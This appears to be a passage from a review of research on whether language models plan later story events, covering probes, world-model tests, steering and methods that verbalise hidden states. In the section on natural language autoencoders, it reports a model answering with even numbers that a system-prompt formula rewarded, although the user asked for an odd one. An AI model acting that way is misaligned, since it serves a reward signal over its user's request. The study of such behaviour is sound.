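The tester's list of what should change depends partly on judgement. Researchers in narrative planning, an older branch of AI, avoid this by describing a story in terms that a program can check. The program keeps a list of facts, such as where each character is and who owns what. Every action has preconditions and effects. To give the girl the boat, for example, the narrator must own it and be where she is. Two actions have a causal link if one makes a precondition of the other true. Buying the boat is linked to giving it away because it makes the narrator the owner. A tester can follow these links forward from an edited fact to work out which later events are no longer possible.

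Wang and Kreminski (2025) used this approach in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* to test language models on three small story worlds. Each model received the characters, places, possible actions and desired ending, and had to write a sequence of actions. A logic program then checked the sequence.

In the first world, a secret agent has to collect the right items, pass the guards and kill a mastermind. The story only has to be causally sound, meaning that every action is possible when it happens. The second world retells Aladdin and also requires characters to act only on goals they acquired earlier in the story. In the third, a western, characters' plans also have to conflict, as when a parent steals medicine for a child with a snakebite and the shop owner wants it back. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded when the model wrote the whole plot in one go.

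| Model | Causal soundness | Character intention | Dramatic conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

Most of o1's failed Aladdin plots were causally sound but included actions without a motive. Aladdin might kill the dragon because it threatened him, then take the magic lamp and cast a love spell for no reason given in the story. Wang and Kreminski suggest that models have trouble with motives because stories often leave them unstated. In larger versions of the story worlds, the plots were usually sensible overall but skipped steps.

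In one successful western plot, o1 had the parent take medicine away from the sick child to heal the child, which conflicted with the child's wish to own the medicine. The plot follows the stated rules but makes little sense as a story, so o1 was not simply repeating familiar scenes.

All five models are now old. The newer models in *Lost in Stories* rarely contradicted themselves, but counting contradictions doesn't catch actions that have no motive. The edited-fact test can also cover motives. In the island story, the narrator gives the boat away because of old age. If the tester makes the narrator 35 and healthy, a model that keeps track of reasons should either give another reason for giving the boat away or have the narrator keep it.

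### Do sequence models keep track of a situation?

Forward simulation requires a representation of the situation and of how it changes. Researchers have looked for both in small models trained on worlds with exact rules, where they know what the right representation would be.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. It never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games, including those with the missing opening, so it had not just memorised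 the games it was trained on.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the hidden states. The best probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the hidden states so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, they could make the model predict moves that were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model uses a simpler code, which represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is rather than whether it is black or white. Simple vector addition can change what the hidden states represent for a square.

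A representation of the board meets only half the definition of forward simulation. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state from an explicit model of how one state leads to the next. A language model could have the first without using the second to look ahead. In the island story, it might represent that the narrator lives by the sea and owns a boat without working out what will happen to the boat.

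Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that legal next moves are a poor test of whether a model has learned a world. Their example is a variant of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A story test can be just as easy to pass. Many objects make a plausible gift in sentence 12, so a plausible gift is little evidence that the model has kept track of anything.

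They proposed two stricter tests, compression and distinction. Compression requires the model to allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Distinction requires it to allow different continuations when the sequences lead to different states. Failing compression resembles making needless changes in the edited-fact test, and failing distinction resembles missing necessary ones.

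The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all of the models' next turns were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But its compression score was 0.10 out of 1, and even a model trained on random routes reached only 0.50. The street map they reconstructed from the random-route model's directions contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers.

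Without detours, the shortest-route model completed 99% of trips legally, but this fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones. The random-route model was much more robust, though it still fell from 99% to 74% when they replaced three quarters of its turns. An edited fact is a kind of detour, because it takes the story somewhere the model would not have taken it.

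In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that forecasts accurately has learned the rule behind what it forecasts. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did well. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have learned to do this easily, but the forces this one predicted followed a nonsensical law, and different samples of solar systems gave different laws. The equivalent in fiction would be a model that can describe how lives usually go but can't work out what follows from an unfamiliar change.

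### A good map with an unreliable position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the hidden states of the taxi model trained on random routes, and their results change what a failed test means. From these states, they identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested, and they could recover most of the streets. When they edited the hidden states to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model's next turn suited the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% for random edits.

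So the model contained a good map, although the routes it generated had suggested a bad one. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to errors about the taxi's location. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of the same hidden state. On long trips with the destination still far away, which were rare in training, the signal for the true position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection could exceed it. When they strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

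A model that fails the edited-fact test may therefore still represent the situation correctly. It may represent the town as being in a desert and still write about the tides, because the information about the town's location had too little influence at the relevant token. But this conclusion does not extend to every taxi model. In the model trained on shortest routes, the same method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections.

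Training can also encourage a model to keep a better record of its situation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. With 75% random detours, it completed 95% of taxi trips legally, compared with 85% for a standard transformer given the same amount of training. Another method, which predicts several tokens at once, also reached 95%, but its compression score was 0.64, compared with 0.71 for the model that predicts its next hidden state.

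### Characters, objects and beliefs

Simple stories have facts about who has what, though they have no official map or board. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama-3-70B handles these facts. In one of the stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills one container with beer, and Carla fills another with coffee. The model then has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

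According to their analysis, the model labels each character, object and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. It stores the labels for Bob and his container together with the hidden state for "beer". To answer a question about Bob, the model uses his label to find the right drink's label, then uses that label to fetch the word. The researchers call each of these steps a lookback. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further lookback adds what the first character has seen.

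The strongest evidence comes from copying hidden states from one story into another. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In the other story, it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Copying a hidden state from the middle layers of the second story into the original made the model answer "beer". That was wrong for both stories, but beer was the first drink in the original, so the hidden state must have carried the answer's position, not the word itself. Copying from later layers made the model answer "tea".

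This is good evidence that a large language model can keep track of facts in a story and use them. However, the researchers tested only 80 short, highly regular stories that the model had already answered questions about correctly, and they didn't have it continue the stories. The mechanism also operates only once a question makes a fact relevant. A model that works this way could pass many edited-fact tests by looking up "desert" when it reaches the gift, without working through the twenty years in between. Long chains of consequences make this harder, because the text doesn't contain the intermediate facts for the model to look up.

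### Written outlines

The discussion so far concerns processes that do not appear in the text. A reasoning model may also write an outline before the story, and a user can ask any model to do so. The outline is then part of the prefix, so the tester can edit it directly.

In an invented example, a model writes an outline in which the narrator moves to an island, teaches the neighbour's daughter to sail, and finally gives her the boat. The tester then has the model write 100 stories from each of several versions of the outline.

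| Outline | Boat given | Telescope given |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | 1 |
| Same plan in different words | 90 | 1 |
| Deleted | 4 | 3 |
| Swapped for one about astronomy and a telescope | 2 | 88 |
| Original, with "boat" changed to "telescope" in the last line | 37 | 52 |

Comparing stories written with and without the original outline shows how much the outline matters overall. Swapping the outline shows that the story follows the outline's content, and rewording it shows that the exact phrasing makes little difference. In the corrupted outline, the last line conflicts with the earlier sailing lessons, and the count of 37 boats suggests that the model also uses the earlier lines. If the boat count had stayed at 91 without the outline, the model would not have needed the written plan for this detail.

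The tester needs the full text of the outline, including any hidden reasoning. If a company shows only a summary of the reasoning, the tester can switch reasoning off where possible and ask for a visible outline. This tests only the visible outline, not the reasoning that would otherwise have been hidden.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They often test this by deleting or corrupting the reasoning on questions with known answers, much as in the table. A model may depend heavily on its written steps for one kind of question and hardly at all for another. Models also differ in this. In the medical game that Baldelli and colleagues ran, keeping the written reasoning helped three models considerably but barely helped Qwen3 32B.

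Written steps can also be wrong in a way that suits the ending. Teoh and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Most mistakes came in the last equation. When earlier steps had made the target unreachable, the models would write a false equation with the target as its result. An outline can contain the same kind of error. It might have the narrator buy a 30,000-euro boat with 24,000 euros in savings and no loan, because the plot requires a boat. The story may match this outline closely and still have an ending that its facts don't support.

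Even if the outline test clearly shows that the boat is in the story because it was in the outline, it doesn't show how the boat got into the outline. The model might have remembered it, derived it from the island or sampled it. The tester can find out more by running the edited-fact test on the outline itself, with the island or the desert in the request.

### Models with a built-in plan

If a test finds no plan in an ordinary model, the test may be too weak to detect one. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a system they built to contain a plan.

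*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, STAR-LDM, which adds a planning step to GPT-2 Large, an older and fairly small language model. After reading the prompt, the system stops producing tokens and starts with a list of 768 random numbers. Over about 50 steps, it turns them into a list that represents the meaning of the text to come. It does this by diffusion, the technique image generators use to turn random noise into a picture. The system then converts the list into a few extra inputs for the language model, which writes the continuation token by token as usual.

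STAR-LDM's plan starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same prompt can have different plans before either generates a word. Like the Free Transformer, STAR-LDM can therefore make a choice that isn't in the prefix.

To see which words depend on the plan, Lovelace and colleagues took the opening "I went to the carnival and" and two possible continuations. They calculated the probability of every token twice, once with a plan that matched the continuation and once with random noise instead:

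effect of the plan = log P(token | text so far, plan) − log P(token | text so far, noise)

The plan mostly raised the probability of words that carry the content. In a continuation about winning a pet fish, these included "ring toss", "gold fish" and the fish's name, "Flash". In the other continuation, they included "mirrors" and "funnel". In the blue boat example, suppose the natural logarithm of the probability of "boat" is −1.2 with the plan and −4.5 with noise (invented figures). The plan then makes the word about 27 times as likely (e^3.3). For a word such as "the", the two logarithms should be nearly equal.

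The researchers made the carnival plans by converting the finished continuations into lists of numbers. The comparison therefore shows that the language model uses a plan when it receives one, but not how well the system's own plans predict its stories. A tester could measure that by having the system generate one plan and sampling 100 stories from it, then sampling another 100 stories, each with a new plan generated from new random numbers. If the narrator gives away a boat in 70 of the stories with the fixed plan and 12 of those with new plans (these figures are again invented), the fixed plan accounts for most of the boat giveaways in the first set.

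Planning also seems to have improved the stories. The researchers gave STAR-LDM and ordinary models 200 four-sentence stories to finish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the endings and preferred STAR-LDM's to those of the larger GPT-2 XL more than 70% of the time for coherence and common sense.

A built-in planner may not have such a clear effect. Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, attached a separate planner to the smallest version of GPT-2 and trained the system on Wikipedia articles. They first sorted sentences into groups by meaning. At the start of each sentence, the planner predicts the groups of up to the next ten sentences, and the language model uses several of these predictions as it writes.

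The planner made the text slightly easier to predict. Mai and colleagues measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 26.67 when the model always received the same fixed plan, 25.56 with plans for one sentence and 25.32 with plans for ten. But longer plans did not clearly make the generated articles' structure more like the originals'. The researchers suspect that their measure of structure was too noisy.

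A test that can't detect STAR-LDM's plan is unlikely to find one in an ordinary model, so its negative results mean little. The Wikipedia planner's plans are harder to detect because they reach the language model but have only a small effect on the text. If a test detects STAR-LDM's plan but misses the Wikipedia planner's, a negative result for the blue boat rules out only a plan with a strong influence on the story.

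## Reading later events from the model's internal states

So far, testing the island story has meant changing the text a model reads and counting what it writes. If the model's weights are downloadable, a researcher can also examine the hidden states at the end of sentence 6 for signs of the boat in sentence 12. These states may show that the model has already computed something about what comes next, although they add no information to the prefix.

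### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for the boat, a researcher has the model write several hundred stories from different requests and saves the hidden states at one point in each, such as the end of sentence 6. The researcher then labels each story 1 if the narrator later gives away a boat and 0 otherwise. A common type of probe, logistic regression, turns the hidden state h into a probability:

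P(boat later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h means multiplying each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adding the results, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the language model.

A hidden state usually contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit a few hundred stories by chance, and only its performance on new stories counts. If a researcher saves several hidden states from each story, all the states from one story have to go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe could be trained on sentence 5 of a story and tested on sentence 6, where it might succeed just by detecting the same characters.

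The first baseline for the probe's score is the base rate, the share of stories in which the event happens. If 16% of stories include the gift of a boat, a predictor that always answers "no boat" is right 84% of the time, so accuracy is misleading. Many researchers use average precision instead. They rank the test stories from highest to lowest predicted probability. For each story with a boat, they calculate the share of boat stories among all those ranked at least as high, and then average these shares. If only the first and third stories have boats, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. A predictor that gives every story the same probability has an average precision equal to the base rate.

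A text-only baseline is harder to beat. It receives the same prefix as the model but not the hidden states.

### How a probe can succeed without a plan

Suppose the test set has 100 stories set on islands and 100 set inland. The narrator gives away a boat in 30 of the island stories and 2 of the inland ones, so the base rate is 16%. The hidden states at sentence 6 clearly indicate whether the story takes place on an island and contain nothing else that bears on boats. A probe trained on them will learn to predict about 30% for island stories and 2% for the rest. Its average precision will be 0.29, nearly twice the base rate, although the model has planned nothing. (These figures are invented.)

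A text-only baseline that looks for the word "island" would also score 0.29, which would show that the probe could reach its score by detecting the setting alone. The researcher could also train and test the probe only on island stories, where detecting the setting no longer helps.

Beating a text-only baseline is less impressive if the baseline is weak. For example, a baseline that checks for the word "island" will miss a story about a lighthouse keeper surrounded by water. The branching test described earlier gives the best possible forecast from the text, and no probe can beat it on average.

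Something like the island shortcut occurred when Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the length of a model's written reasoning from the first few hidden states. The probes did well when the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. But the model worked through the list item by item, so its reasoning was longer for longer lists, and the list's length was visible in the prompt. The predictions were much worse when the length of the reasoning depended on the route between two points in a network.

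*Internal Planning in Language Models* raises other criticisms of probing. A probe's score depends partly on the probe's size and the amount of training data, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. A probe could therefore detect the boat in a hidden state at sentence 6 even if that information has no effect on sentence 12.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model may use early information later without having computed it for that purpose. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, by Wu, Morris and Levine, distinguishes between breadcrumbs and pre-caching. Suppose sentence 5 of the island story is about the tide. If the model represents the sea there because this helps it predict the next few words, and the same representation happens to make "boat" easier to predict in sentence 12, the representation is a breadcrumb. If the model also works out during sentence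 5 which of the narrator's possessions would suit a child, that is pre-caching, because it doesn't help predict the words about the tide. A probe could predict the boat in both cases.

Wu and colleagues separated breadcrumbs from pre-caching by changing how models are trained. In ordinary training, an error in predicting a later token also adjusts the computations at the earlier tokens that fed into it, so a model can learn to prepare for later tokens. In what they call myopic training, they blocked these adjustments, so the computation at each token was adjusted only for errors in the prediction made at that token. A model trained this way can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. The performance gap between the two kinds of model indicates how much pre-caching contributes, and from this comparison they concluded that small language models pre-cache very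 little on ordinary text.

The method requires training a model from scratch, so it can't determine where one boat came from. Pre-caching also doesn't meet the earlier definition of latent planning, because a model could prepare information for sentence 12 without that information affecting sentences 7 to 11.

### From the next few words to the whole answer

Early studies tested predictions only a few tokens ahead. In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues recovered information about several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state. At that distance, a correct prediction may mean only that the model is in the middle of a familiar phrase.

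Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict properties of an entire response before the model had written any of it. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They saved the model's hidden states for each prompt, let it respond, and recorded a property of the response. They then trained a small neural network to predict that property from the saved hidden states.

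One property was the length of the response. The predicted lengths correlated strongly with the real ones for the instruction-trained models, and positively but more weakly for the base models. Another was the main character in a story. The prompts asked for a story about an animal, and the probes predicted which of four animals the model would choose. They did better than chance for both the base and the instruction-trained models. When the researchers trained the probes on prompts from one collection and tested them on another, accuracy fell but stayed above chance.

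These results fit the idea that models choose a character before they begin, but a probe could beat random guessing even if the model had not made that choice. The models always took the most likely token, so each prompt fully determined its story, and a good enough predictor could have worked out the animal from the prompt alone. For example, a prompt that mentions a pond would favour different animals from one that mentions a farmyard. A later replication, covered in the next section, tests whether the information the character probe reads affects the story.

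Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the stories, up to the word before the animal appeared. Accuracy began high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers suggest that the models first form an overall plan, then concentrate on local wording, and finally return to the plan. A simpler possibility is that the model represents the choice of animal differently in the middle of a sentence, so probes trained on hidden states from the end of the prompt detect it less accurately. The information can't have disappeared, because the choice was just as determined in the middle of the story as at the start.

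Larger models gave better predictions than smaller ones of the same family. The probes also predicted a response's length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most instruction-trained models' estimates were only slightly better.

### Upcoming events in 2,000 stories

Length and a choice among four animals are crude summaries of a story. Jung and colleagues measured distance in events in their October 2026 study. They collected 500 stories from each of four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights (versions of OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral), using the prompt "Write a long story". They turned hidden reasoning off and set the temperature to 0.9.

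Another model, gpt-6-sol, then marked the main events in each story. It found 23,355, or nearly 12 per story, and gave each one or more of three labels. An internal event changes what a character thinks, feels or wants. A social event changes a relationship, and a world-state event changes something in the story's physical world, including who owns what. The gift of the blue boat would count as a world-state event and probably also as a social one.

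Three people read 30 of the OLMo stories to check the labels. A majority of them accepted 92% of the model's events as main events, compared with 29% of passages about minor actions and 5% of control passages that were plainly description or background. For events that all three accepted, their majority labels agreed moderately well with the model's on internal events and very well on world-state events.

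The researchers saved the hidden states at the end of each event and trained probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that and so on. They split each model's stories into 300 for training, 100 for choosing the settings and 100 for testing, keeping each story within one group. For the text-only baselines, they converted the same prefix into a list of 3,072 numbers with a Google embedding model and trained the same kind of probe on those numbers. One baseline embedded the whole prefix at once, and the other averaged the embeddings of the prefix's separate parts.

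The table gives the average precision for the next event, averaged over the three labels. The column for the last three sentences comes from a supporting analysis.

| Model | Hidden states | Whole prefix | Averaged parts | Last three sentences | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Qwen | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Gemma | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
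| Mistral | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The hidden states gave the best predictions for every model. For three of the four models, the last three sentences predicted the next event better than either version of the full text, so some of the useful information must be in very recent text.

The probes also beat the base rate for later events, but by less. Their advantage was between 0.08 and 0.16 for the fourth event ahead, and it remained statistically significant up to the fifth event for OLMo and the ninth for Gemma. However, they beat the text-only baselines only for the next event. For later events, the better baseline was sometimes ahead, for example by 0.057 for Mistral at the fifth event. The hidden states preserve the whole prefix, so in these cases the probes must have failed to extract information that was there.

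A story's general direction could explain the long-range results. A story about a feud will probably contain more social events than one about a storm, and this is as clear from the text as from the hidden states. The hidden states' advantage in predicting the next event suggests that the model has already begun to work out what happens next. However, the probe predicts only the type of event. At the end of sentence 11, a successful probe might indicate that something social is about to happen, but that could involve a boat, a telescope or a quarrel.

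All the stories began with the same prompt, so any information the probes used to tell one model's stories apart came from text the model had already written.

### Steering OLMo and Gemma

Jung and colleagues also tested whether they could use the probe to control the stories. The weights of a probe for social events define a direction in the space of hidden states. They added this direction to one layer's hidden states, or subtracted it, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then wrote. They tried changes from 1 to 32 times the standard deviation of the hidden states along that direction. As a control, they made changes of the same size in a random direction.

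OLMo generated 100 stories for each condition. At a strength of 16 standard deviations, adding the social direction raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At 32, adding it raised the share by 26 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 33. The random direction lowered the share by 7 to 8 points at these strengths, so not every change was specific to the social direction. At strengths of 4 or less, neither adding nor subtracting the social direction had a reliable effect.

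Adding the social direction also changed other parts of the stories. At 16 standard deviations, it reduced the share of internal events by 7 percentage points and the share of world-state events by 10. At 32 standard deviations, seven of the 100 stories contained no main events, and eight had disruptive repetition.

Gemma's probe predicted social events about as well as OLMo's, but steering failed, so a probe that predicts well does not necessarily provide a direction that controls the model. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, weak pushes had no clear effect. At 8 standard deviations, pushes in both directions reduced the share of social events, and most stories broke down. At 16 and 32 standard deviations, all of them broke down.

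Even the OLMo result isn't evidence of a plan. The push acted on every token, so it could have made each sentence a little more social without changing any decision made in advance. Pushing by 16 standard deviations also takes the hidden states far outside their usual range. Pushing along a "boat" direction in the same way would probably put more boats in the text, whether or not the model normally plans them.

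### Horizons and roads not taken

The researchers behind *Internal Planning in Language Models* avoided supervised probes. They first compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From these counts, they calculated the mutual information between two codes A and B, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

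I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

The sum covers all pairs of values. If A and B are unrelated, the result is zero. If each has two equally likely values and A always determines B, it is one bit.

One code summarised the model's computation over the prefix, and the other its state just before it wrote a later token. In the artificial grammar task, the mutual information between the two codes fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. The pattern was different in the path-finding task, where a small model received a list of connections in a network and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the route had two intermediate points, the prefix code contained more information about the second than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may have worked backwards from the goal, as a person might.

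Each network also had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no intermediate points. When the model solved a case, the researchers tested whether its computation over the prefix was related to the correct route it did not take. They divided the computation's mutual information with that route by its mutual information with the decoy, so a ratio above 1 means the computation was more strongly related to the unused correct route. They compared ordinary training with training to predict several upcoming tokens at once.

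| Route length and training | Ratio | Routes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points, next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points, several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 points, next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points, several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models retained some information about an answer they did not give. This doesn't show that they compared the two routes and picked one, because a model working out which points lead to the goal would represent parts of both routes even without comparing them. The researchers use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

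A story has far more acceptable endings than these networks have routes, and the prompt doesn't list them. So we can't use these ratios to infer whether a model whose story is heading for the boat also represents a telescope or a set of house keys.

### Looking ahead during written reasoning

If models plan far ahead, the answer should be readable from their hidden states well before they finish reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of problems with Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model they had trained on the same tasks. They expected the smaller model to show how much planning was possible, because its reasoning was shorter and more settled.

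In the task about even and odd counts, the probe's probability for the correct answer stayed at chance, about 50%, until the model had counted the last digit. It then jumped to 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. In the network task, the answer became readable only when the model had found a complete route or closed a loop.

On questions that depended more on common sense or general knowledge, the signal appeared earlier, and the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But these predictions were correct less often than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan. When they skipped the reasoning wherever the early prediction had high confidence, Qwen3-32B answered 16% of common-sense questions without it, and average accuracy across all the tasks hardly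 changed.

The probes were also used to predict the reasoning itself. For the smaller model, their top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy declined for later tokens, except in tasks with a very regular format.

These findings help explain why Dong and colleagues found early signs of a story's main character. A prompt can suggest an animal straight away, but a rough impression of a list isn't enough to determine whether a digit appears in it an even number of times. Parts of the island story may differ in the same way. A probe might detect early that the story is heading for a gift by the sea. But if the gift depends on whether 24,000 euros in savings will cover a boat, we would expect the probe to detect the outcome only once the model has done the sum.

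### Natural language autoencoders

A probe can detect only what its training labels cover, so one trained to detect boats won't show that the model is preparing to mention a telescope. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn hidden states into words without a list of labels.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single hidden state from the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original hidden state. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The researchers measured success as:

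variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean hidden state)

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and 1 means they are perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into hidden states, then added the difference to the model's own state at the line break.

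With a strong enough push, the rabbit disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state outright with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier research had linked to rhyme planning.

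The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem because its edit didn't name the number the model should write. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt, and the resulting push produced more odd numbers than a random push did. The model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, though, and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

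The method also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model began to write in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

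The descriptions often contain false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes one that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. These checks covered only claims about the text given to the model, and nobody can check claims about the model's plans in the same way.

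The larger difficulty with the blue boat is that the verbaliser is itself a language model and can guess. If the hidden state clearly represents an island, the verbaliser may add a boat because islands and boats are often mentioned together. Its early training may encourage such guesses. To get readable descriptions, the researchers first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to describe what a language model would use to predict the next part of a text, and descriptions of this kind tend to mention what might come later.

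A text-only baseline would help here too. As an invented example, suppose the descriptions at the end of sentence 6 mention a boat in 11 of 20 attempts. If another copy of the model reads only the six sentences and mentions a boat in 10 of 20 guesses about what comes next, the descriptions add almost nothing to what can be guessed from the text. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so covering every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and a researcher would have to choose which tokens to examine.

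### The Jacobian lens

The other method, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of words instead of a description. It starts from the fact that a small change in a hidden state alters the model's later computations and so the scores of the words it might write. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers calculated it for many positions in a thousand texts and averaged the results for each layer:

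J = average of ∂(final-layer state at t′) / ∂(hidden state at t), for all t′ from t onwards

Multiplying a hidden state by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer, at the current token and later ones. The model's ordinary last step then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. Averaging removes effects specific to one text.

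The researchers tested the method on several Claude models, including with a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the list contained "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the directions for "fight" and "light" in the hidden states, leaving the rest unchanged, and the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed both the final word and the word before it, which matches both parts of the definition of latent planning. However, this is one couplet, and the distance is a few words rather than six sentences.

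Larger tests used facts that a model needs but doesn't write. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, replacements produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, researchers made the same replacement, such as France with China, in prompts that asked for different facts. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. Failures tended to occur where the original word had been only weakly present.

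A word can also appear on the list by association alone. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". So "boat" may well appear after "island" in sentence 2 even if the model isn't preparing a story about a boat. To judge whether the word reflects more than association, a researcher would need to compare this story with island stories that end differently.

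Even a clear reading doesn't prove that the model uses the word for the task at hand. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever task they set. Replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changed the model's answer when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Continuing a text seems to depend less on these representations than answering questions about it does.

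Story writing may be partly similar. When the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token from a range of layers, the graded quality of the models' stories fell only slightly, although the stories contained less language about what experiences feel like. Performance at writing a sonnet fell much more in a separate test that removed the directions from a wider range of layers.

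The basic lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could show "boat" but not "the neighbour's daughter" as a unit. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the list becomes a prediction of the next token. In the layers between, the lens captures at most a tenth of the variation in a hidden state. If "boat" is missing from the list at the end of sentence 6, the model may still represent the boat in a form the lens can't detect.

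## Altering internal states to see whether a plan shapes the story

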